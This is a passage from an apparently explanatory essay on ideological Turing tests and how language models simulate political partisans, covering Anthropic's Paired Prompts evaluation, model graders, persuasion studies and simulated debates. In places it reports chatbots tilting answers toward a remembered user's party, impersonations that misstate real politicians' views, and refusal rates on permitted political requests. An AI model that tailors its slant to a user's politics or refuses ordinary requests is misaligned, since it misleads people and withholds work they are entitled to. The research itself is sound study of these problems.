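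Several results contradicted reasonable expectations. Readers were no better at judging statements about their own party than about the other one, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans were as good as weak ones at pretending to belong to the other party. Having friends or neighbours from the other party made little or no difference. Readers also thought the writers of fake statements sounded just as partisan as the writers of real ones.

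### How much a hundred words can prove

These results are hard to reconcile with research finding that each party holds exaggerated beliefs about the other. Part of the explanation may be that people use surveys to express dislike. A Democrat who tells a researcher that Republicans hold some outrageous view may just mean "I don't like Republicans", and would drop the exaggeration when paid to be convincing. Experimental History also points out that researchers choose which misperceptions to ask about, and probably pick ones they expect to be large.

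But the test may have been easy. One reader of the results observed that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph is not much different. Most Americans know which party favours abortion rights and which wants less immigration, and 100 words leave room for little more. Real partisans who write 100 words for a small payment may also rely on stock phrases, so the impostors may only have had to match a low standard.

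A longer statement or a conversation might be harder to fake. Caplan's version included an hour of questions, as the critic wanted, so that judges could ask people why they believed something or what they thought of contrary evidence. The researchers agree that longer texts and questioning are worth trying but aren't sure either would help. Many sincere partisans would struggle to write 1,000 convincing words about their own beliefs, and questioning might make everyone look suspicious.

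Some evidence suggests that the fakes contained clues that people missed. One statistical program identified real and fake statements correctly about 70% of the time, and a version that also used a small language model did better, although other programs did no better than the human readers. To see how a program could detect what people miss, suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of real Democrats' statements mention abortion and 70% of the fakes do. Mentioning abortion wouldn't make any single fake look wrong, because many real Democrats mention it too. But a program that labels every statement mentioning abortion as fake, and all the others as real, will be right 70% of the time.

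A reader who sees one statement can't tell whether the writer has misjudged the party as a whole, which limits what the test can establish about any simulation. An impostor can pass by resembling one plausible member of a party. Someone could pass every time by imitating the same stock Democrat, and so could a model that simulated a party without dissenters. The result is therefore compatible with the finding of Jeoung and colleagues that people think the average member of each party is more extreme than they are.

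The researchers also tried a language model as the judge. In May 2024 they gave the paid version of ChatGPT, which they believe was GPT-4, the same instructions and 48 of the statements. It accepted statements as genuine even more readily than the human readers did, including an obviously sarcastic fake. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model can replace partisan judges.

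### Arguments that opponents would agree with

The test can be scored by agreement as well as by detection. In *The Ideological Turing Test* (*Cognitive Science*, 2025), Brand, Brady and Stafford measured whether people agree with arguments for their own side written by opponents. This avoids rewarding an impostor for spelling mistakes and other signs of sincerity unrelated to the argument.

They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of three disputes: veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each participant imagined talking to someone on their own side and wrote three reasons that person might give, then did the same for the other side. Another 1,200 people rated the arguments from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) without knowing which side had written them. Each argument received ratings from ten people on each side.

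The test had two standards for passing. Under the absolute standard, a rater from the imitated side had to choose "agree" or "strongly agree" (6 or 7 on the scale). Under the relative standard, the rating had to reach the average that this side gave its own members' arguments, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Position | Rating of real supporters' arguments | Rating of opponents' imitations | Pass rate, relative | Pass rate, absolute |
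|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| For COVID-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against COVID-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |

The second row shows why a test needs genuine arguments for comparison. Vegans seem to do badly at imitating non-vegans under the absolute standard, but non-vegans are also lukewarm about each other's genuine arguments. Their average rating of 4.49 rounds to 4, so under the relative standard an argument passed even when a non-vegan chose "neither agree nor disagree". This corrects for the lukewarm ratings, though it also makes passing much easier.

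Brand and colleagues leave open whether pass rates of 54% to 71% are surprisingly good or bad. The average ratings are easier to interpret. Imitations scored within about a quarter of a point of the real arguments on veganism and Brexit, but 0.57 and 0.75 points lower on vaccines. People evidently have a fair idea of what their opponents would say, though less so on vaccination.

The researchers' editing contributed to this result. They rewrote the arguments in the first person and removed insults. For example, a remark about idiots who expect vaccines to make them magnetic became a statement that the writer expects to become magnetic. Ratings of the edited text therefore measure the reasons fairly well but not the way of arguing. The study also tested typical arguments rather than steelmen, because the instructions were to give what the other side might say, not its best case.

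The press covered the paper for its finding that people who pass are less hostile to their opponents. The size of this link depends on the subject and the standard for passing. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative standard, those figures were 58% and 56%.

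The large difference on veganism probably has little to do with understanding. Non-vegans passed the absolute standard far more often than vegans. Vegans are also presumably quicker to call their opponents immoral, since many of them object to eating meat on moral grounds. Comparing people who passed with people who failed therefore largely meant comparing non-vegans with vegans. Under the relative standard, on which the two groups did equally well, the difference was two points.

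A correlation also can't show whether understanding reduces hostility or whether friendlier people make more effort to understand. Brand and colleagues mention both possibilities. They had expected people who often read about a subject or discuss it with opponents to do better, but found no evidence of this.

An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue either their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. Arguing the opposite side reduced animosity over the issue and shifted people's own positions. The drop in animosity was large after writing but had faded about two weeks later, whereas the drop after a debate lasted. The sample is small for four combinations of task and side. If the benefit comes from the effort of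 making an opponent's case, people who have a chatbot make the case for them may not get that benefit.

### Anthropic's goal for Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic again applied the test to a machine. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour the company wants in political conversations. Claude should use neutral terms, stay accurate and not volunteer political opinions. It should usually give the best case for a viewpoint when a user asks for it, and it should be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support".

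The two verbs set a demanding standard. A straw man fails because its supposed supporters would not recognise it, and the left-leaning critic's case against handgun licences, from the earlier example, might fail for the same reason. An argument that meets the standard is close to a steelman in the strict sense. Unlike Caplan's test, the standard does not require anyone to mistake Claude for a conservative, as long as conservatives endorse its account of what they think.

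Anthropic encourages this behaviour in two ways. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. The other is character training, a form of reinforcement learning. Developers write traits in the first person, and training rewards the model for responses closer to those traits so that it produces more like them. Anthropic has trained models on political traits of this kind since early 2024 and describes the process as experimental.

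One of Claude's traits is that it tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". An impostor in Caplan's chat room has nearly the opposite aim, which is to sound like a liberal among liberals. Claude can pursue both aims if it keeps its own voice neutral and adopts a partisan one on request. But a model trained to sound like neither side could keep some of that caution when it speaks as a Republican or a Democrat. Another trait discourages rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views, which might weaken a persuasive case even when a user has asked for one.

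None of the traits Anthropic published rewards Claude for describing conservatism in a way that conservatives accept. The closest is explaining different perspectives with nuance, which a model could do even if no adherent agreed that the explanation was right. Rewarding a model based on adherents' own judgments would be a different kind of training.

### Paired Prompts

Anthropic measures the results with a method it calls Paired Prompts. Each pair contains two requests on one topic from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic health care policy and another about the Republican equivalent. The 2025 evaluation had 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analysis of evidence and funny stories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the responses on three measures:

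- **Even-handedness** is whether both requests receive equally helpful responses, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives** is whether a response acknowledges the other side through caveats, counterarguments or expressions of uncertainty.
- **Refusals** are cases in which the model declines to help.

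Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treats these four as about equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Llama also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok.

Anthropic tested the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores. GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the lack of a system prompt. Llama's score is probably too low to be explained this way, especially since Llama had its system prompt.

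### Equal treatment and faithful treatment

An even-handed model can misrepresent both sides. Suppose a user asks for the case for and against the handgun licences in the earlier example. The model replies that supporters want licences because they trust the government more than their neighbours, and that opponents reject them because the Second Amendment settles the matter. It gives each side three polished paragraphs, two statistics and a historical parallel. A grader comparing depth, engagement and evidence would find no imbalance. But most of the invented opponents were thinking of a house far from the nearest police station, and the supporters might be just as surprised by the reasons attributed to them.

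A faithful pair could even lose marks. If one side argues mostly from personal experience and the other from crime statistics, accurate portraits of the two will contain unequal amounts of evidence. The grader looks for evidence of similar strength, so a model would score better by strengthening the first side's case or weakening the second's.

The measure of opposing perspectives is even less suited to judging a simulated partisan. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its responses, more than any other model. Such caveats help a reader who wants a balanced account, but frequent use of them would make an impostor in Caplan's chat room easier to spot.

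Anthropic presents the evaluation as a measure of even-handedness, and comparing the two responses suits that purpose. It catches models that argue well for one party and weakly for the other, and so misrepresent at least one of them. It does not test whether either side would recognise and support the arguments written for it, because no partisans judged the texts for that, as they did in the human experiments.

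### Models as graders

Critics object that a Claude model graded Claude's own answers. A grader might favour text in its own style or miss a slant it shares. Anthropic responded by having other models repeat some of the grading. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with one another 85% of the time.

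These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. If two graders each call 90% of pairs even-handed but choose which ones at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 92% is still well above that. But graders can agree and still be wrong, and models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. Morris and colleagues inferred that different companies' models share biases when they simulate voters, and they could also share biases when they judge political writing. The lower agreement among people may partly reflect real differences of opinion about what counts as fair, which a panel of similar models would not represent.

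The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders on a sample of 250 prompts. They differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses in which one politely noted that the issue was complex and never did what the user had asked. It also accepted pairs in which one side's case was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. Claude's stricter reading seems right here, but Llama's low score evidently depends partly on which model is grading.

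Anthropic lists other limitations. The evaluation concentrates on American politics, gives every topic equal weight regardless of how much the public cares about it, and covers one response to one short prompt. Scores can change from run to run. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and other definitions could produce quite different results. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun or improve the test.

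Companies have commercial reasons to want a good score. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* describes President Trump's "Woke AI" order, which requires political neutrality from chatbots whose makers do business with the government. However, the order's definition of bias refers to the government's positions on contested subjects such as diversity programmes. A developer can use an automatic score to show that its model treats the parties symmetrically. Showing that members of each party accept how the model describes them would take a lot of people and wouldn't obviously satisfy the order.

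### Scores in 2026

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from requests to write humorous stories with a political point or to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The test still used 1,350 pairs and a Claude grader. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

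In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This machine-run site found no information on how many prompt pairs were used, who graded them or the margin of error, so it ran a small test. A judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. This eases the worry that only a Claude grader would approve of Claude. But even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a failure rate of about 8%, so the test can't confirm the 99%.

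Claude models already score so high on Paired Prompts that the test can barely distinguish one model from the next. Finding any remaining problems with how Claude represents the two parties would require a different test.

### Other definitions of bias

OpenAI has its own evaluation, described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It consists of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, ranging from an angry liberal one through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

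- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older GPT-4o and o3, which scored 0.107 and 0.138. Neutral questions produced little bias and emotional ones produced moderate bias. Angry liberal prompts made the models less objective than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias, but most real responses presumably had nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that only about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues.

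OpenAI's test is even further from Caplan's than Paired Prompts is. It counts one-sided coverage as a fault only if the user has not asked for it, so it largely sets aside requests to make a party's case. A model could get a perfect score without being able to defend a tariff as a Republican would.

The results were very different when researchers forced models to choose between candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. The design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Few users seem to make such requests. In Anthropic's sample,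 about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

A model with a strong preference may still represent the other side accurately. Caplan devised his test for people who openly disagree with the view they imitate, and he expected some of them to pass. The forced choices don't show how well Grok represents Democrats or GPT represents Republicans, but they are a reason to test it.

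A chatbot that remembers its user can show a subtler slant. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) had 160 Americans in five states put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer without knowing whether memory was on. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The personalised answers rarely differed in tone or sources and almost never recommended a vote, so the slant seems to come from what they emphasised.

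The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but the shift favours the side the user already supports. A Democrat and a Republican who ask ChatGPT about the same Republican candidate may therefore get slightly different descriptions. An evaluation that sends every prompt from an account with no information about the user would miss this difference.

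## Arguments and debates written in a party's voice

Tests such as Paired Prompts compare a model's arguments with each other. Other researchers have shown a model's arguments to readers and recorded whether the readers changed their minds, thought the words were genuine, or guessed the intended politics. Written arguments contain reasons and a style that survey answers leave out, so these experiments are closer to what people encounter when a chatbot plays a Republican. But an argument can persuade readers, seem genuine, and convey the intended politics without resembling what Republicans say.

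### Persuasion in a partisan role

In late 2023, Hackenburg and colleagues showed 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, messages on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. Participants read one message per issue, written by GPT-4 as a partisan Democrat, GPT-4 as a partisan Republican, GPT-4 with no role, or a professional political consultant, except for a control group that read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for each position on several 100-point scales.

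Writing in a party's voice made almost no difference to how persuasive the messages were. Compared with messages written without a role, those in the voice of the reader's own party moved opinion 1.2 points more when they argued for one of the three propositions and 1.3 points less when they argued against one, but neither difference was statistically significant. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were also not reliably more persuasive than those in the other party's voice. They were more persuasive in two cases, by 4.3 points when arguing that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points when arguing against vaccine mandates.

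In the voice of the reader's party, GPT-4 was 4.9 to 6.7 points more persuasive than the consultants on the right-leaning side of each issue, and about equally persuasive on the left-leaning side. All the consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing against their own beliefs. There is some evidence that disagreeing with the side one argues matters less than one would expect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either a human or GPT-4 on randomly assigned sides, and whether the human opponents agreed with their side had no significant effect on how persuasive they were.

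None of this shows that GPT-4 sounded like a partisan, because an argument can persuade readers without resembling what the group actually says. In the earlier handgun example, the strongest argument against licences would probably persuade more readers than the one most members of the group use.

According to the *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*, GPT-4 was 3.7 points better at convincing Democrats that elections are rigged when it wrote as a Democrat than when it had no role. This was the role's clearest benefit, although few real Democrats would have written such a message.

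Telling a model which side to argue has a much larger effect than giving it a party. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss a policy with a model. Models told to argue one side moved voters' opinions over 10 points further than models not told to take a side, which had no detectable effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked readers to guess each author's party. For the role-played messages, they were right 46% of the time. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have encoded the parties' beliefs inaccurately or reduced each party to an off-putting stereotype. A simpler explanation is that the prompts banned overt party cues and GPT-4 argued both sides of every issue in both roles, so a reader who judged by the position alone would have been right half the time.

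The messages written without a role are a better benchmark. Readers attributed 51.1% of the simulated Democrat's messages to a Democrat, but also 44.8% of the messages without a role. They attributed 41.6% of the simulated Republican's messages to a Republican, and 35.4% of those without a role. So when GPT-4 could not choose its position or mention a party, giving it a role raised the share of messages that readers attributed to that party by only about six percentage points.

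### Debate answers that seemed more real than the originals

Readers who cannot identify a party may still find an imitation of a particular person convincing. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, using 520 answers from 2020 and 2021 episodes of BBC1's Question Time, a programme in which panellists take audience questions. Half of the panellists were politicians, and the others included business people, journalists and doctors.

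For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article and answered as that person in about 200 words. In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated real and generated answers, believing that all of them came from the programme.

Participants rated the generated answers as more authentic than the real ones. As a rank correlation, where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum, this preference was 0.55 when participants saw one answer at a time, 0.28 when they saw the real and generated answers side by side, and 0.25 when they read one answer with the speaker's biography. The generated answers had a much larger advantage in relevance and coherence, at around 0.8.

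The survey defined authenticity as how likely it was that the speaker had really said these words in a debate. Few viewers could remember what a panellist said about one question three years earlier, so most participants must have judged whether the answer fit their idea of the person. They did this with some care, since authenticity ratings fell when Herbold and colleagues attributed a real answer to a randomly chosen panellist who had not given it. But it is easier to notice that an answer belongs to someone else than to notice that a plausible answer gets the speaker's opinion wrong.

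Participants judged about half of the generated answers to differ in content from the real ones. The researchers examined 50 of these pairs more closely.

| How the two answers compared | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both addressed the question and took the same side | 16 |
| Only the generated answer addressed the question | 14 |
| Both addressed the question but took different sides | 13 |
| Both addressed the question, which did not require taking a side | 5 |
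| Only the real answer addressed the question | 2 |

From the 13 pairs whose answers took different sides, Herbold and colleagues estimate that about 13% of all generated answers contradicted the panellist's position. The true figure may be higher, because they sampled only from pairs that participants had judged to be different and assumed that the rest contained no contradictions. Ratings of authenticity were also almost unrelated to whether the generated answer matched what the panellist had said, with a correlation of −0.16.

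The 14 cases in which only the generated answer addressed the question are another kind of error, because politicians often avoid questions on television and an accurate simulation would sometimes do the same. GPT-4 Turbo also got the panellists' style wrong. It hardly ever wrote "I think", which they used often, and it repeated more of the question's wording. Participants did not judge the generated answers worse for these differences, although a detection program could tell them from the real ones 89% of the time.

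The comparison also favoured the model because it compared composed text with live speech, and a few participants pointed out that the panellists had no time to prepare. A generated answer could therefore seem more like a politician's considered opinion than the politician's own words did, even if it misstated that opinion.

### Arguments that are easy to recognise

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) studied whether models respond differently to left-wing and right-wing users. They needed arguments with recognisable politics, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write them. For each of 62 political propositions, the model wrote three arguments in favour and three against from each of five orientations, from radical left to radical right.

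Orientation and position therefore varied separately. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. Five annotators labelled 100 of the arguments and correctly identified the assigned orientation in 92% of cases, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. They could have inferred little from the position alone, so they must have relied mainly on the reasons.

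The result is far better than the 46% for GPT-4's role-played messages, but the newer model is only one possible cause. GPT-5.6 Sol had a description of each orientation's values, while GPT-4 had a party label and an instruction to avoid party cues. Elbouanani and colleagues had also checked by hand that the arguments fitted their assigned profiles, so the annotators read text already screened for the quality they were trying to detect.

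A high recovery rate can also indicate stereotyping. In an invented example, 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing people oppose a tax increase, and each gives one main reason.

| Main reason | Left-wing opponents | Right-wing opponents |
|---|---|---|
| It burdens workers | 30 | 10 |
| The state is overreaching | 5 | 35 |
| I can't afford it | 65 | 55 |

A reader's best strategy is to guess "right" for overreach and "left" for the other two reasons. That gets 95 of the left-wing opponents and 35 of the right-wing ones correct, or 65% overall. If a model makes every simulated left-wing opponent talk about workers and every right-wing one about overreach, the same reader will be right every time. The simulated opponents' side is easier to identify because the model has left out the reason that most real opponents give.

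The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same annotators could identify the orientation of real people from equally short arguments. If they could do so only 65% of the time, the simulated arguments would be exaggerated. Easily recognised arguments suit an experiment about how models treat the left and the right, but they don't show that anyone on either side argues this way.

Elbouanani and colleagues also used real arguments from 5,376 debates on the website Debate.org. By the end of a conversation, models accepted or amplified the arguments of simulated users 54.5% of the time when those users chose their own positions and arguments, compared with 21.4% for the real debaters. The researchers attribute the gap to their instructions, which told the simulated users to keep defending one position and to press the model when it resisted. The real debaters had been addressing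 another person, and they might narrow a claim, answer an objection or move on to something else.

### Simulated debates and the pull of the model's own views

A simulated partisan can change position during a debate, but not in a single message. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) simulated debates between Democrats and Republicans using GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B. All three models are now obsolete, but researchers have since returned to the problem the study revealed.

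1. The researchers chose four issues on which a 2023 Pew survey had found the parties especially far apart: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration.
2. The model wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, which included a partisan position on each issue.
3. A third participant had only the prompt "You are an American". The researchers treated its answers as the model's own leaning.
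4. The participants took turns to speak. Before the debate and after each round, they rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The ratings stayed out of the transcript, so they could not influence the discussion.
5. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different characters and averaged the ratings.

The third participant's ratings stayed about the same, and the partisans' ratings moved toward them. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the model leaned toward the Democrats, and the simulated Republicans gave up much of their initial position. On illegal immigration it leaned toward neither party, and both sides moved toward the middle. Most of the change came in the first round.

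The simulated partisans drifted in the same direction when the researchers removed the third participant. Two Republicans debating each other became more moderate, and pairs of Democrats also moved toward the model's leaning. The Republicans had no opponent to accommodate, so chatbots' tendency to be agreeable probably doesn't fully explain the drift.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's leaning. They had a simulated Republican answer 100 general political questions 20 times each, and trained Mistral 7B further on the 2,000 answers, which took under ten minutes on one graphics card. The debaters kept their original life stories. In new debates, the Democrat, the Republican and the third participant all rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a simulated Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. This is good evidence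 that the model's leaning causes the drift, since the researchers changed only the model.

Real partisans seem to behave differently, at least in like-minded company. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which Labour and Conservative supporters discussed government policies in groups, and those in single-party groups became more polarised. They did not have people debate the four American issues, so the comparison also involves a different country, topics and format. They also tracked ratings rather than the content of the speeches, and a character could in principle keep arguing firmly after its rating had softened.

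Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* In an earlier experiment, people had rated how strongly they believed a political statement, seen other participants' ratings, and then been able to revise their own. The researchers built digital twins of 341 of these people from their demographic traits and personality scores. They then had 12 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families play the twins and see the same ratings the real people had seen.

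The measure of conformity was the correlation between how far the other participants' average was from someone's first rating and how far that person then changed it. For people the correlation was about 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. The six models without a reasoning step averaged 0.47. The models also changed their ratings more on average than people did.

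Some of the difference may be an artefact. Both quantities subtract the person's first rating, so random variation in that rating raises the correlation even without any influence. The models also ran at a temperature of 1.2, and the added randomness could make the average change larger. The models probably conform more than people, but by less than measured.

### Leanings that vary by issue

If simulated partisans drift toward the model's own views, the direction should depend on the issue. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to answer policy questions as an American voter and compared their answers with those of 60,000 respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey. On the 46 questions from 2022, every model they placed on the scale fell on the Democratic side overall.

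The results varied more on individual issues. About half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, while about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. On health care, government spending, climate and welfare, most models were to the left of strong Democrats. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most were between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Mistral Large was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

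A Republican simulated by Mistral Large might therefore drift left in a debate about health care but not in one about policing. Aldahoul and colleagues did not simulate debates, so this prediction combines two separate findings. It fits the older results fairly well, since illegal immigration was the one issue on which debaters simulated by GPT-3.5 did not drift toward the Democrats.

The leaning seems to come largely from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The base versions were mostly near the political centre, and tuning moved all three left, close to the average strong Democrat. Tuning also made their answers more consistently liberal across issues, which could make it harder for a model to play someone with mixed views.

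A model's leaning also affects whose arguments it accepts. In the conversations that Elbouanani and colleagues reconstructed from Debate.org, four Qwen and Llama models ended up accepting 39.0% of left-wing users' arguments, 15.5% of right-wing users' and 3.3% of radical right users'. The models' preference for left-wing positions does not fully explain this gap. When simulated users defended conservative positions, the models accepted 37.0% of left-wing users' arguments and 10.8% of radical right users'.

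Elbouanani and colleagues changed this preference by further training two Qwen3 models on matching articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. After training on Wikipedia articles, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one, but after training on Grokipedia articles it was 1.2 points less likely. The larger model favored left-wing users by 8.6 points after the Wikipedia training and by 0.1 points after the Grokipedia training.

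These models were not assigned a party role. But when one model plays both sides of a debate, the same preference could make its simulated Republican concede to its Democrat more easily than the reverse. A researcher might mistake this for persuasion and conclude that the Democrat had the better arguments.

### Models that keep to an assigned ideology

Some newer models adopt an assigned ideology much more readily. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, and measured how much the answers changed between a left-wing and a right-wing prompt. When the prompt simply told a model to take a left or right position, most models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed their answers. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, released four months after GPT-4.1, changed theirs substantially on both kinds of question.

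Other models changed their answers more when shown a few political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers than when given a label, and more examples had a stronger effect. But when the researchers reworded the test questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved in the wrong direction. They had apparently been reacting to the form of the questions more than to their political content. The two GPT-5 models still moved in the correct direction, and in a final test they adapted in all six languages. Llama 3.3 70B barely adapted in English.

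Age and size don't fully explain which models pass, because Gemma 2 2B, a very small and older model, also adapted well in the tests that included it. Adapting well doesn't mean that a model represents a group accurately. A model would get the highest possible score if it gave the most left-wing answer to every question under one prompt and the most right-wing answer under the other, but real Democrats and Republicans don't answer that way.

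Simulated partisans can also hold a position for longer than GPT-3.5 did, rather than giving way within a few turns as Taubenfeld's debaters did. Elbouanani and colleagues inspected 100 of their five-turn conversations, in which Qwen and Llama models played the users. In 94, the simulated user kept defending its assigned position and the exchange stayed coherent without repetition. But these users had explicit instructions to stand firm, and the researchers revised their prompts several times because earlier versions had produced more repetition. They also checked only what the users argued, not whether their ratings of an issue would have softened.

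Instructing a model never to concede removes the drift but does not reproduce how real people argue. They concede some points and refuse to concede others, partly because of what their party thinks.

### Motivated reasoning

In psychology, "motivated reasoning" means processing information in a way that favours a conclusion one already wants to reach. For example, a partisan may accept a weak argument because their party supports the policy, or dismiss a strong one because it comes from the other side. People can also be motivated by accuracy, and then they pay more attention to the quality of the arguments.

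*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The four original experiments had 8,558 human participants. In one, people read arguments about oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a bill on the legal status of immigrants who arrived as children. Those who also learned that the parties were far apart on the issue moved toward their own party's position and rated its arguments more favourably, while those who learned that the parties were not polarised did not.

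The researchers checked whether average support for a policy rose and fell in the same pattern for models and people across the versions of an experiment. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when their orders are reversed. The best result was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in an experiment about an energy law. The same model scored −0.26 in the experiment about drilling and the DREAM Act.

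People's support for a policy also matched their ratings of the arguments more closely than the models' support did. Across the versions of the two experiments that measured both, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.90 for people and between 0.19 and 0.77 for the models. Bias could explain people's closer match, because under motivated reasoning someone who wants to support a policy also tends to find the arguments for it strong.

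The models often declined to answer, and only three of the ten answered often enough to compare support in all four experiments. Asking models for their reasons before asking them to rate their support made them answer more often and brought their support closer to their own argument ratings, but it did not make them more like people.

However, the main tests did not assign the models a party, so they could not test for party loyalty. The researchers partly allowed for this by comparing the models' responses with those of Democrats where the original results were split by party. They also gave several models full personas, including party, ideology and interest in politics, and repeated an experiment about fracking and carbon nanotubes. The correlations stayed below 0.24. That experiment had only 12 versions, too few for a precise correlation, and it tested reactions to politicised science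 rather than to a party's endorsement.

Pate and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models with assigned personas did show motivated reasoning. These results leave it unclear whether a simulated Republican who hears that Republicans oppose a bill will judge the arguments for it more harshly, as many real Republicans would. Most of the models in the replication were small, and it did not include GPT-5 mini and nano, which adapted readily to an assigned ideology.

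## Conversations with a simulated member of the other party

A conversation with a simulated opponent can change what someone believes about the other party and how they feel about it. The hope that it will improve both comes from contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. The theory holds that meeting members of another group, under good conditions, reduces prejudice against the whole group. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a later review of more than 500 results, which suggests that contact might work by teaching people about the group, making them less anxious about dealing with it and increasing their empathy for its members. The changes in anxiety and empathy seem to matter more than the knowledge. Other researchers dispute how strong the evidence is.

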